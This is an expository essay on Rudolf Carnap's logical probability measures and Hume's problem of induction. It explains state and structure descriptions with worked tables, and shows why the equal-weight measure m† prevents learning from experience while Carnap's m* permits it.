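# Carnap's logical probability measure and the problem of induction

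## Hume's problem and the idea of a logical prior

Inductive logic, as Rudolf Carnap used the term, is a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis that goes beyond it. Carnap (1891–1970) was a German-born philosopher and a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted philosophy to use the methods of modern logic and science. He spent most of his working time on inductive logic from the early 1940s until his death. His plan was to take a very simple world, list every way it could be, and assign each a probability before anyone had observed anything. The ordinary rules of probability would then determine what to expect after any observation. The hard part was choosing the initial probabilities, because Carnap wanted to do so on logical grounds alone. His best-known choice, the measure m*, gives uniform worlds more weight than varied ones, and someone who starts from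 it can learn from experience.

### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), asked what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has done so in the past. A deductive argument for this expectation would have to show that it is contradictory for past bread to have nourished people and the next loaf not to. But there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes, that the sun will not rise tomorrow, or that something falls from the clouds looking exactly like snow but tasting of salt. An argument from experience also fails, because concluding that such inferences will keep working from the fact that they have worked so far is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.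 Hume called this "going in a circle".

Hume accepted that people make inferences from experience, and thought only a fool or a madman would dispute its authority, but he wanted to know what the reasoning was. He also noticed that people trust a regularity much more after a hundred instances than after one, even when the hundred are all alike, and he could find no process of reasoning that would account for the difference. A theory of degrees of support at least has the right form to describe this difference, since a degree can rise with each new instance. Carnap knew that describing it is less than Hume asked for, and held that a proof that induction must succeed was "neither possible nor needed", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*.

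### How a prior fixes what anyone can learn

Suppose someone is about to draw two balls from an urn, and each ball is either black or white. Counting order, there are four possible outcomes. A *prior* is a probability assignment that someone makes before taking any evidence into account. Here are two priors for these outcomes.

| First ball | Second ball | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | 0.4 | 0.1 |
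| black | white | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| white | black | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| white | white | 0.4 | 0.1 |

On either prior, the probability that the second ball is black is 0.5. Now the first ball comes out black. The *conditional probability* of a hypothesis h given evidence e is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of e. Carnap wrote m for the prior and c(h, e) for the result, which he called the *degree of confirmation* of h on e:

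c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e)

Let e be "the first ball is black" and h "the second ball is black". The probability of h given e is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 under prior A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 under prior B. After seeing the same black ball, someone who holds prior A becomes more confident that the second ball is black and someone who holds prior B becomes less confident, though both obey the rules of probability.

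Once someone has chosen a prior, calculating probabilities after a draw requires no further judgement. Carnap (1955) illustrated this in *Statistical and Inductive Probability* with four balls and sixteen possible cases. He invited readers to assign any fractions they liked to the cases, provided the fractions summed to one. Their choice fixed the probability of every hypothesis about the balls given any possible evidence, so in choosing a prior they had also chosen a complete method of learning.

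In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap accepted that the weights should change with experience and showed that they already do. After we learn e, every case that e rules out gets weight zero, and the weight of each remaining case is divided by m(e). These revised weights give exactly the same answers as the formula above. The prior therefore determines in advance how the weights will change.

Nobody has ever been without evidence, and a prior in Carnap's sense does not describe anyone's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats his talk of initial belief as a teaching device. On its account, if a scientist's actual degrees of belief are rational, they are the result of conditioning the prior on everything relevant that the scientist knows.

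### Two concepts of probability

Carnap thought that much of the quarrel about probability came from using one word with two meanings. *Probability1* is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. *Probability2* is the long-run relative frequency of one property among things that have another. The frequency theorists Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach had a theory of probability2, while the economist John Maynard Keynes and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had theories of probability1. Carnap found the controversy between them "futile" and held that science needs both concepts. Reichenbach disagreed. According to Sznajder's *Probability and confirmation in logical empiricism* (2021), he held that the frequency interpretation would serve wherever anyone talks of probability.

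Carnap's 1955 paper illustrates the difference between probability1 and probability2 with three observers of a single die. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube. The second also knows that it carries a heavy load favouring one face, but not which one. The third knows that the load favours the ace. For the second observer, the probability1 of an ace is still 1/6, because any preference among the faces would be arbitrary. But he would contradict what he knows if he gave each face a probability2 of 1/6, because that would amount to predicting that all six faces will turn up equally often. The third observer should give the ace a probability1 above 1/6. The die's physical properties are the same in all three cases, so the differing values of probability1 must belong to a hypothesis taken together with some evidence, not to the die. Carnap also tied these values to betting. If h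 has probability 3/5 on e, then someone who knows e and nothing else relevant would be unreasonable to bet on h at odds higher than 3 to 2.

Carnap shared most of this view with Keynes. In *The Meaning of Probability*, the first chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) described probability as a logical relation between two sets of propositions, the premises and the conclusion of an argument. He compared calling an opinion probable without giving the premises to calling a place "three miles distant" without saying from where. Once the premises are given, the degree of belief they justify is "not subject to human caprice". When people say that Darwin's evidence makes natural selection probable, Keynes argued, they don't just mean that they feel inclined to agree with him. Frank Ramsey looked for the relations Keynes described, could not find them, and took an entirely different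 approach. Keynes believed that nobody could define the relation in simpler terms. On Carnap's reading, he also thought that it has a numerical value only in special situations such as games of chance, and that elsewhere people could at best compare probabilities, and sometimes not even that. Carnap wanted an explicit definition that would yield numbers.

### Confirmation as partial entailment

Carnap built on ideas from Vienna, whose history Sznajder recounts. Ludwig Wittgenstein had sketched probability as a proportion among the cases that make propositions true, and Friedrich Waismann elaborated the idea in talks to the Vienna Circle in 1929. The set of cases in which a sentence is true is called its *range*. If the range of e lies wholly inside the range of h, then h is true whenever e is, so e entails h. If only part of the range of e lies inside the range of h, then e partially entails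 h, and c(h, e) measures how large that part is.

In the two-ball example, "the first ball is black" entails "at least one ball is black", so the degree of confirmation is 1 on both priors. "The first ball is black" does not entail "both balls are black", which is true in only one of the two cases where the first ball is black. That case makes up 0.8 of the weight of the range on prior A and 0.2 on prior B. Counting cases would give 0.5, but it gives each case the same weight, which is a third choice of prior.

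The analogy with deduction is weakest here. We can tell whether one range lies inside another without measuring either, but the degree of partial inclusion is undefined until we choose a measure. Carnap said this in the passage where he introduced the idea. A degree of confirmation therefore belongs to logic only to the extent that there are logical reasons for choosing one measure over the others.

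### The principle of indifference

The traditional way to choose prior probabilities is the *principle of indifference*, which gives alternatives equal probabilities if you know of no reason to favour one over another. It is plausible, and it gives the expected answers for a die or a shuffled pack. But it is inconsistent when stated without restriction, as Carnap showed in criticising Jeffreys, who had accepted a strong form of it. If someone knows only that every ball in an urn is blue, red or yellow, they have no reason to favour "blue" over "not blue" for the first ball drawn, so each gets 1/2. "Not blue" means red or yellow, and they have no reason to favour either, so red gets 1/4. If they start by asking about red instead, the same reasoning gives red 1/2 and blue 1/4.

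The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we spread probability evenly over side length, the probability that a cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. Those cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so spreading probability evenly over face area gives 1/4 instead. Spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8. Someone equally ignorant about length, area and volume has no basis in that ignorance for choosing among the three answers.

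In 1945 Carnap concluded that the principle "must be abandoned". The general theorems of probability do not depend on it, and they hold for every prior that gives no case zero probability. They can be used to calculate new probabilities from old ones, but by themselves they determine a degree of confirmation only in some special cases, where it is 0 or 1. Carnap judged this part of the theory, taken alone, "quite useless for application".

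Carnap therefore kept a restricted version of the principle. By 1955 he wanted one strong enough to yield the theorems he was after and narrow enough to avoid the contradictions, so he applied it only to one fixed division of properties, the one that draws every distinction available in the subject under discussion. If that division is blue, red and yellow, nobody may repeat the argument with "blue" and "not blue". This restores consistency, but it is much less clear that it removes the arbitrariness, since the probabilities now depend on which division someone chose. Sznajder reports that Carnap's inductive logic was criticised mostly for relying on one version of the principle after another. Carnap replied that he meant the principle only for a reasoner who knows nothing beyond the structure of the language.

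### "Objective", "logical", and what explication allows

Carnap called degree of confirmation both *objective* and *logical*, and Branden Fitelson's *Inductive Logic* quotes the passages from *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) that define these terms. It is objective in that its value for a given hypothesis h and evidence e is "entirely independent of what any person may happen to think" about those sentences. It is logical in that it does not depend on contingent facts. Given a measure, the value of c(h, e) follows from what h and e mean. You need observation to find out whether e is true, but not to work out how far e supports h, and no later discovery could show that you had worked it out wrongly. If the next ball turns out to be white, it is still true that "black" had a probability of 0.8 on the earlier evidence.

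Neither sense settles which measure to use. Carnap's idea of *explication* bears on that choice. To explicate a concept is to replace a vague notion already in use with an exact one, roughly as temperature replaced the everyday notion of warmth. The new concept should be close enough to the old one to stand in for it, precise, useful for formulating general laws, and as simple as those requirements allow. Before constructing it, one specifies which uses of the old word it should capture. For probability1, according to Sznajder, Carnap began with three: a measure of evidential support, a fair betting quotient, and an estimate of a relative frequency.

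Carnap compared inductive logic with Aristotle's deductive logic. People reasoned deductively long before Aristotle wrote down any rules, but his rules let them do it consciously and with fewer mistakes. Inductive logic was meant to do the same for habits of inference that everyone already has. This modest aim makes it awkward to call the resulting probabilities objective. One explication can be better than another, but two might serve about equally well and still assign different numbers to the same h and e. Each number would then be objective given its own measure, while the choice between the measures would rest on judgements of usefulness and fit. In 1950 Carnap claimed only that m* improved on earlier proposals, though it may not have.

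### Total evidence

A theory that gives a value of c(h, e) for every h and every e does not determine what anyone should believe, because e may leave out relevant information. An observer who knows that a die favours the ace can truly say that an ace has probability 1/6 on the evidence that the die is a cube, but would be foolish to bet on that basis. Carnap therefore adopted the *requirement of total evidence*, which says that when someone applies inductive logic to a real decision, e must include all the relevant information that person has. A juror who calls the defendant probably innocent means probably innocent given everything presented at the trial and any relevant general knowledge. Carnap placed the requirement in the methodology of induction, outside inductive logic proper, so that he could advise people on their decisions while keeping the values of c(h, e) free of any reference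 to persons.

Critics often called the requirement unrealistic. No one can write down everything they know, and Carnap's former student Richard Jeffrey doubted that experience comes in sentences of which a person is certain. A glimpse of something may only shift a person's probabilities among several alternatives without making any of them certain. The strongest thing the person is certain of may then be an empty logical truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, which leaves nothing useful to substitute for e.

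### The main works

Carnap's position moved over the years, mostly towards admitting more measures as reasonable.

- 1945: "On Inductive Logic", his first outline of m*, and "The Two Concepts of Probability", on probability1 and probability2.
- 1950: *Logical Foundations of Probability*, the full treatise, with m* in an appendix. A second edition followed in 1962.
- 1952: *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, in which an infinite family of measures takes the place of one.
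- 1963: *The Philosophy of Rudolf Carnap*, known as the Schilpp volume after its editor, Paul Arthur Schilpp. Hilary Putnam and other critics wrote essays for it, and Carnap replied.
- 1971 and 1980: "A Basic System of Inductive Logic", which appeared in two parts after Carnap's death.

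## State descriptions, and why weighting them equally blocks learning

Carnap used a formal language to list exactly the ways a world might be, so that he could then weigh them. This language, L_N, has N names, each for a different individual, and a few basic predicates. He allowed predicates for relations between individuals, but most of his results concern one-place predicates, which stand for properties such as being black. The rest of the vocabulary is ordinary logic: "not", "and", "or", "every", "some" and a sign for identity.

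An *atomic sentence* in such a language attributes one basic property to one individual, as "Pa" attributes P to a. Affirming or denying each atomic sentence and joining the results with "and" gives a *state description*. It settles everything the language can express about these individuals, so it describes one complete possible world. With three individuals and the single predicate P, there are three atomic sentences and therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 state descriptions.

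| | a | b | c | Unequal weights | Equal weights (m†) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | P | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 2 | P | P | not P | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | P | not P | P | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 4 | P | not P | not P | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 5 | not P | P | P | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| 6 | not P | P | not P | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| 7 | not P | not P | P | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| 8 | not P | not P | not P | 1/6 | 1/8 |

The number of state descriptions grows quickly. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Carnap and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel consider a village of three inhabitants, where a census records only whether each person is male or female and young or old. That already makes six atomic sentences and 64 state descriptions. Seven individuals and three predicates give more than two million state descriptions.

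The method works only if every combination of affirmations and denials is possible. If the basic predicates included both "bachelor" and "married", some lines of the table would be contradictory. The same would happen if two names stood for one person, since a could then never have P while b lacked it. Carnap therefore required atomic sentences to be logically independent, meaning that no collection of them, affirmed or denied, may entail another one or its denial (Psillos and Stergiou 2024, *Probability and Induction*).

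### Ranges and regular measures

We can now define the range of a sentence more precisely, as the set of state descriptions in which it is true. The range of "Pa and Pb" consists of lines 1 and 2 of the table. In the census, "a is female" is true in 32 of the 64 state descriptions. "a is a young man and b is a young woman" is true in only four, because it leaves open only the sex and age of c. The denial of "a is an old woman, b is an old man and c is a young man" is true in 63, because it rules out a single state description. A logical truth has all 64 in its range and a contradiction has none.

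To get probabilities, Carnap assigned a positive number to every state description so that the numbers add up to 1. The measure of any other sentence is the sum of the numbers for the state descriptions in its range, or 0 if the sentence is a contradiction. He called any such measure *regular*. The unequal weights in the table are Psillos and Stergiou's example. With these weights, "Pa and Pb" has measure 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, and "Pa or Pb", which fails only on lines 7 and 8, has measure 2/3. Degrees of confirmation then follow as before.

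The weights have to be positive because no later evidence can raise a weight of zero. Someone who gave line 1 zero weight at the start would have to deny that all three individuals are P even after seeing that two of them are. Regularity requires only that every logical possibility be open at the start, so an enormous number of measures satisfy it.

### The equal measure m†

The regular measure m†, shown in the last column of the table, gives every state description the same weight. It looks like the obvious choice because, before any experience, there seems to be no reason to think one state description less probable than another. This measure applies the principle of indifference only to the finest alternatives that the language can express, which avoids the contradiction over coloured balls. The measure of a sentence is the fraction of state descriptions in which it is true. Carnap admitted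 that m† has an even simpler definition than m*, the measure he preferred.

Suppose someone who starts from m† observes that a and b are both P. Only lines 1 and 2 are consistent with this observation. They have equal weight, and c is P on one of them, so the probability that c is P is 1/2, the same as before the observation. It would also be 1/2 if neither a nor b had been P, which would leave lines 7 and 8.

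This isn't an accident of small numbers. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved that under m† any two sentences with no atomic sentence in common are independent, and the proof is just counting. Let e be the evidence and h the hypothesis. Sort the atomic sentences of the language into those that occur in e, those that occur in h, and the others. Say there are x ways to affirm or deny the sentences of the first group, y ways for the second and z for the third, so that there are xyz state descriptions altogether. If e is true on s of its x ways and h is true on t of its y ways, then

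- e is true in s·y·z state descriptions, so m†(e) = s/x
- h is true in x·t·z state descriptions, so m†(h) = t/y
- both are true in s·t·z state descriptions, so m†(h and e) = st/xy

Dividing the last measure by the first gives c†(h, e) = t/y, which equals m†(h). As long as e is not a contradiction, it leaves the probability of h unchanged.

In the census, let e be "a and b are both female" and h be "c is female". Two atomic sentences occur in e, one occurs in h, and the three about age occur in neither, so x, y and z are 4, 2 and 8. There are 16 state descriptions in which e holds, 32 in which h holds, and 8 in which both hold. The probability of h given e is therefore 8/16, or one half, the same as the initial probability of h. A report on some individuals never shares an atomic sentence with a prediction about others, so under m† the prediction's probability stays the same however many individuals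 are observed.

Weighting state descriptions equally also prevents learning about correlations between properties. Suppose the census-taker has met a thousand men, all of them young, and now learns that the next inhabitant is a man. The probability that he is young is still 1/2, because the atomic sentence "he is young" does not occur in the evidence.

### A hundred observations that count for nothing

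Carnap made the point with a language of 101 individuals and one predicate, P. It has n = 2^101 state descriptions, each with measure 1/n. Let e be the statement that the first hundred individuals are all P, and h the statement that the last one is. Then "e and h" is itself a state description, so its measure is 1/n. The evidence e is true in exactly two state descriptions, one in which the last individual is P and one in which it is not, so its measure is 2/n. The probability of h given e is therefore 1/2. Replacing any of the hundred observations with their negations doesn't change the calculation, so the probability of h is 1/2 whether 100, 50 or 0 of the observed individuals are P.

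Carnap concluded that choosing m† would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He thought this plainly contradicted the basic principle of inductive reasoning and rejected the measure as "entirely inadequate". He and Bar-Hillel later turned this objection into a formal requirement, which philosophers usually call *positive instantial relevance*, that finding that one individual has a property must raise the probability that another has it. Under m† that probability stays unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* notes that m† also fails the requirement that, in the long run, the probability for the next individual should approach the frequency observed so far.

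Equal weighting is a neutral starting point, but it blocks learning, partly because the state descriptions consistent with the evidence still have equal weights. For each one in which the next individual is P, there is another that differs only in that the next individual is not P. The evidence concerns only the individuals already examined, so it cannot rule out one of these state descriptions without ruling out the other.

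Equal weights on state descriptions also produce very unequal weights on frequencies. For a hundred individuals, only one state description makes all of them P, while vastly more make about half of them P. Roughly 96 per cent of all state descriptions have between 40 and 60 individuals with P. Someone who adopts m† is therefore about 96 per cent sure, before observing anything, that the proportion will be close to even. After examining a hundred individuals and finding that all are P, this person is still about 96 per cent sure that between 40 and 60 of the next hundred will be.

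That opinion is sometimes right. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair should expect heads with probability 1/2 after any run of tosses, and m† gives this answer. But the gambler already knows that the coin is fair, whereas anyone who uses m† has to treat every basic property like a fair coin before knowing anything. Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept the measure for limited use because it is easy to calculate with and they thought its results could be approximately right where experience has little or no influence.

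Some evidence is still relevant under m†. If someone learns that at least two of the three individuals in the table are P, lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain possible, and c is P on three of the four. The probability that c is P rises from 1/2 to 3/4 because the evidence is partly about c. Similarly, someone who knows that 70 of 100 balls are black gives probability 0.7 to any particular ball being black. Carnap showed that this inference, from a whole population to one of its members, gives the same result on every measure that treats all individuals alike, as m† does. But m† cannot support the inference from examined individuals to unexamined ones, which is the one that worried Hume.

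### Wittgenstein and Waismann

Carnap believed that Ludwig Wittgenstein had already proposed m† in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). Wittgenstein analysed every proposition into elementary ones, which correspond to Carnap's atomic sentences. The *truth-grounds* of a proposition are the combinations of truth and falsity among the elementary propositions that make it true. At 5.15 he defined the probability that a proposition r gives to a proposition s as the fraction of r's truth-grounds that are also truth-grounds of s. Cuffaro's *Wittgenstein on Prior Probabilities* works through an example with three elementary propositions, which carries over directly to the table above. "At least one of the three is P" is true on seven lines, and b is not P on three of them, so the proposition gives "b is not P" the probability 3/7.

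This is the counting rule of m†, and Carnap said that Wittgenstein seemed to mean the same function but had not examined the consequences of his definition. That is a little harsh, because Wittgenstein states one consequence a few lines later, at 5.152, where the probability of one elementary proposition given another is 1/2. Learning that "a is P" therefore leaves the probability of "b is P" at 1/2. This is the simplest case of the failure to learn, though Wittgenstein did not present it as a failure.

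Wittgenstein probably wrote these remarks largely against the kind of theory Keynes was developing at Cambridge, as Coates argues in *Keynes, Wittgenstein, and Probability in the Tractatus*. On that theory, probability is an indefinable relation that we grasp by intuition. If the truth-grounds fix the ratio, no such extra relation is needed. In June 1919 Wittgenstein wrote to Keynes that his manuscript contained a few lines on probability which he believed would "solve the essential question", to which Keynes added two exclamation marks.

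Wittgenstein is a less suitable target for Carnap's objection on Cuffaro's reading, which holds that he was explaining what probability statements mean, not offering a method for calculating probabilities. He also let people include hypothetical laws of nature among their premises. If I assume that all A are B and learn that the next thing is A, I can be certain that it is B, whatever the measure. The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright objected that observed statistics suggest the laws in the first place, which makes the logical theory superfluous. Cuffaro replies that observations are necessary but not sufficient for adopting such a law. Even if Cuffaro is right, people must then get from observed cases to unobserved ones by adopting laws, and the theory of probability does not give them the guidance Carnap wanted on when to do so.

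Friedrich Waismann, who took up Wittgenstein's idea in Vienna, treated counting cases equally as one convention among many. According to Belabas and Raïd, in *L'analyse logique des probabilités selon Waismann*, he allowed any measure on ranges that is never negative, gives contradictions zero and adds up over incompatible propositions. He suggested choosing a measure that agrees with statistical experience and leaves as few deviations as possible, with some regard to usefulness and simplicity. This removes the need for m†, but Carnap could not choose his prior this way, because it was supposed to come before any statistics. He needed a reason for unequal weights that did not depend on experience.

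### Unequal weights are not enough

Any prior that lets someone learn about one individual from others must give some state descriptions more weight than others, since equal weights make the individuals independent. Unequal weights don't guarantee such learning, however, and Psillos and Stergiou's happen not to allow it for a. On their weights, a has probability 1/3 of being P. If we learn that b is P, lines 1, 2, 5 and 6 remain, with a total weight of 1/2. Lines 1 and 2, on which a is also P, have a combined weight of 1/6, so the probability that a is P is still 1/3. Any other evidence about b and c also leaves it at 1/3.

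Favouring one uniform world is not enough either. Suppose each individual has a 9/10 probability of being P, independently of the rest. The world in which all three are P then has probability 729/1000, far more than any other. Yet someone with this prior who finds that a and b both lack P will still give c a 9/10 chance of having it because, as with m†, observing some individuals never changes the probabilities for the others.

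Prior A, in the two-ball example, did allow learning, because it favoured agreement between the balls without favouring either colour. If we instead give each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, we have m† for two individuals, and learning the first ball's colour doesn't change the probabilities for the second. Carnap's m* favours agreement in worlds of any size.

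## Structure descriptions and the measure m*

Psillos and Stergiou's weights for three individuals don't allow learning about a, and they are also odd in giving a and b different probabilities of being P. The probability is 1/3 for a and 1/2 for b, although nobody has observed either one and they differ so far only in name. Carnap ruled out all such measures by requiring a measure to be *symmetrical*, meaning that swapping the names of individuals changes no probability. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*.

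Two state descriptions are *isomorphic* if swapping names turns one into the other. In the table of eight state descriptions for a, b and c, lines 2, 3 and 5 are isomorphic because exactly two individuals are P in each. A symmetrical measure gives isomorphic state descriptions equal weights. Psillos and Stergiou's measure is not symmetrical, since it gives line 2 a weight of 1/12 and line 5 a weight of 1/6.

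### Carnap's argument for symmetry

Carnap gave his main argument in 1950, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic* quotes at length. Suppose someone knows that a and b are P and knows nothing else that is relevant. Different measures will assign different probabilities to "c is P", and the argument doesn't determine which is right. But the person should assign the same probability to "d is P" as to "c is P". c and d may in fact differ greatly, but the evidence includes nothing about either, so it stands in the same logical relation to both predictions.

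Deductive logic treats all individuals alike. For example, "c is P" entails "c is P or a is P", and the entailment still holds if we replace c with d throughout. Carnap wanted inductive logic to do the same, and concluded that "logic should not discriminate between the individuals".

He also thought that everyone who had written about probability1 took the principle for granted. They would ask how probable it is that another thing has some property, given how many observed things had it and how many did not, without thinking it necessary to say which things these were. The British philosopher W. E. Johnson had stated the principle explicitly in 1924, as his "permutation postulate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carnap had read the passage and taken notes on it, but had evidently forgotten it by the late 1940s. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) describes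 exchangeability as the basic postulate of the theory, and says that the early Carnap regarded such principles as requirements of rationality.

Symmetry allows the probabilities for two individuals c and d to differ when the evidence e distinguishes them, as when e includes the fact that c is rusty and d is new. In 1971 Carnap explained that he required symmetry only of the initial measure. A person's actual degrees of belief rest on experience and can be rational without being symmetrical. Carnap also limited the requirement to names that have the same logical nature. In some languages, names mark places in a mathematical structure, as numbers do, so swapping two names can change more than labels.

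The argument is convincing if support depends only on the logical form of h and e, which renaming individuals doesn't change, but less so to someone who doubts that support is a logical relation. An unsymmetrical measure obeys every rule of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on interpretations of probability objects that Carnap's symmetry axioms are "hardly logical truths". Subjective Bayesians, who take probabilities to be a person's degrees of belief, treat exchangeability as an assumption that someone may or may not make about particular data. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had made exchangeability central to his theory as an assumption of this kind.

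### Why symmetry is not enough

The measure m† is symmetrical, since it gives all state descriptions the same weight, isomorphic or not. So is the measure on which each individual has a 9/10 chance of being P independently of the others. On both measures, evidence about one individual leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged. Prior B, from the two-ball example, is symmetrical because it gives "black, white" and "white, black" the same weight, and regular because it gives no outcome zero probability. Yet it does even worse than the other two measures, since seeing a black ball lowers the probability that the next is black from 0.5 to 0.2.

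No symmetrical measure for three balls can agree with prior B about the first two. With only two colours, at least two of the three balls must have the same colour, so at least one of the three pairs matches. A symmetrical measure gives every pair the same probability of matching, so that probability must be at least 1/3. Prior B gives the first two balls a probability of only 0.2 of matching.

The minimum probability of a match rises with the number of balls. Ten balls form 45 pairs, and at least 20 of those match even when five balls are black and five white, so the minimum is 4/9. As the number of balls grows, the minimum approaches 1/2. If black and white are equally probable at the start, a matching probability of exactly 1/2 means that the first ball's colour has no bearing on the second's. So if a symmetrical measure starts from even chances and can be extended to any number of balls,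 drawing a black ball can't make a white one more probable.

J. Humburg, in *The Principle of Instantial Relevance* (1971), and Haim Gaifman, in a paper in the same volume, studied the general case. For a regular and symmetrical measure that extends to any number of individuals, finding that one individual has a property never lowers the probability that the next one has it. But symmetry doesn't guarantee that the probability rises, and under m† it doesn't change. Carnap wanted it to rise, so he needed a further condition.

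### From structures to m*

Symmetry makes the remaining choice much smaller. Carnap joined all the state descriptions isomorphic to one another with "or" and called the result a *structure description*. It gives the number of individuals of each kind, but not which ones they are. The eight state descriptions for three individuals and one predicate fall into four structures, in which three, two, one or no individuals are P. For 101 individuals there are 2^101 state descriptions but only 102 structures. Since a symmetrical measure divides each structure's weight equally among its state descriptions, someone who accepts symmetry only has to decide how much weight each structure gets.

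Carnap's measure m* assigns equal weight to every structure description and then divides that weight equally among the state descriptions belonging to it. The table shows m* and m† for three individuals, with the lines numbered as before but grouped by structure.

| Line | a | b | c | Structure | Weight of structure in m* | m* | m† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | P | three P | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
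| 2 | P | P | not P | two P | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | P | not P | P | two P | | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 5 | not P | P | P | two P | | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 4 | P | not P | not P | one P | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 6 | not P | P | not P | one P | | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 7 | not P | not P | P | one P | | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 8 | not P | not P | not P | no P | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Before any observation, the probability that c is P is the total weight of lines 1, 3, 5 and 7. In m* this is 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2, the same as in m†. Now suppose we learn that a is P. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 4 remain, and their total weight in m* is also 1/2. Both a and c are P on lines 1 and 3, which together weigh 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The probability that c is P, given that a is, is therefore

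c*(c is P, a is P) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

In m† the same two lines weigh 1/4, and the probability stays at 1/2.

If b is also P, only lines 1 and 2 remain. Line 1 has three times the weight of line 2 in m*, so the probability that c is P rises to 3/4. If b is not P, lines 3 and 4 remain with equal weights, and the probability falls back to 1/2.

Carnap presented the same construction to a wider audience in 1955, using four balls, each black or white. Their sixteen state descriptions fall into five structures. Each structure gets a weight of 1/5, which its members share equally. Suppose the first three balls are black, white and black. If the fourth is black, the state description is one of four with three black balls, so its weight is 1/20. If the fourth is white, the state description is one of six with two balls of each colour, so its weight is 1/30. The probability that the fourth ball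 is black is (1/20) / (1/20 + 1/30), or 3/5. After three black balls, it would be 4/5.

These results do not depend on the number of unexamined individuals. In a language with names only for a and c, three structures would each have a weight of 1/3, so "a and c are both P" would have a measure of 1/3, as in the table. Carnap stated in 1945 that this holds for every sentence that does not contain "every" or "some". Someone who uses m* to predict the next ball therefore does not need to know how many balls are in the urn.

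### The general formula

When there are several predicates, it helps to describe each individual by the most specific property the language can express, which Carnap called a *Q-property*. The census language has four: young woman, old woman, young man and old man. Every individual has exactly one. A language with p basic predicates has k = 2^p Q-properties.

A state description assigns one Q-property to each of the N individuals. Let N1 be the number of individuals with the first Q-property, N2 the number with the second, and so on up to Nk. A structure description gives only these numbers. We need to know how many structures there are and how many state descriptions belong to each to find the m* weight of a state description.

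To count the structures, draw N dots in a row and separate them into k groups with k − 1 bars. For the village of three, "two young women and one young man" becomes two dots, two bars, one dot and one bar, because there are no old women between the first two bars and no old men after the last. Each way of arranging the dots and bars stands for one structure, so the number of structures is

(N + k − 1)! / (N! (k − 1)!)

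For the village this is 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20.

To count the state descriptions in one structure, put the N individuals in any order, which can happen in N! ways. Give the first N1 of them the first Q-property, the next N2 the second, and so on. Reordering individuals within one of these groups doesn't produce a new state description, so the number of different ones is

N! / (N1! N2! ... Nk!)

The m* weight of a state description is 1 divided by both of these numbers. The N! cancels, and the result is

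m* = N1! N2! ... Nk! (k − 1)! / (N + k − 1)!

Here are the values for the village.

| Inhabitants | Number of structures | State descriptions in each | m* of each state description | m† of each state description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of one kind | 4 | 1 | 1/20 | 1/64 |
| two of one kind, one of another | 12 | 3 | 1/60 | 1/64 |
| all of different kinds | 4 | 6 | 1/120 | 1/64 |

Adding a predicate changes how quickly someone learns. Fitelson's *Inductive Logic* uses a language with two individuals, a and b, and two predicates, which has sixteen state descriptions and ten structures. If the predicates represent sex and age, a and b are both women in three of the ten structures: two young women, two old women, or one of each. "a and b are both women" then has measure 3/10, and "a is a woman" has measure 1/2, so learning that a is a woman raises the probability that b is one from 1/2 to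 3/5. If sex were the only predicate, it would rise to 2/3.

The definition of m* also covers predicates for relations, such as "taller than", but the formula does not. Carnap noted in 1945 that logicians could not yet say how many structures a finite language with relations has. Weitkämper (2021), in *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming*, points out that m* also plays a special role in finite model theory, the branch of logic that studies structures with finitely many elements. Some theorems in that field describe how the probability of a sentence changes as the number of elements grows, and logicians use m* when they want to count isomorphic structures as one.

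### Why uniform worlds gain

Carnap's language with 101 individuals and one predicate, P, shows how much m* and m† differ. It has 102 structure descriptions, from no individuals being P to all 101 being P, and m* gives each of them 1/102. Only one state description makes all 101 individuals P, so m* gives it the full 1/102, whereas m† gives it 1/2^101, or about 4 in 10^31.

Suppose that someone has examined a hundred of the 101 individuals and found that all are P. Two state descriptions are consistent with this evidence. In one, the last individual is also P, and the weight is 1/102. In the other, the last individual is the only exception. Any of the 101 individuals could have been the only exception, so m* divides this structure's weight equally among 101 state descriptions, and each gets 1/(102 × 101). The first state description therefore has 101 times the weight of the second, and the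 probability that the last individual is P is 101/102, compared with 1/2 under m†.

Uniform worlds have more weight in m* than in m† because few state descriptions share the weight of a uniform structure. By contrast, there are about 2 × 10^29 state descriptions in which exactly 50 of the 101 individuals are P, and they share a total weight of 1/102. Each has about an eighth of the weight that it has in m†.

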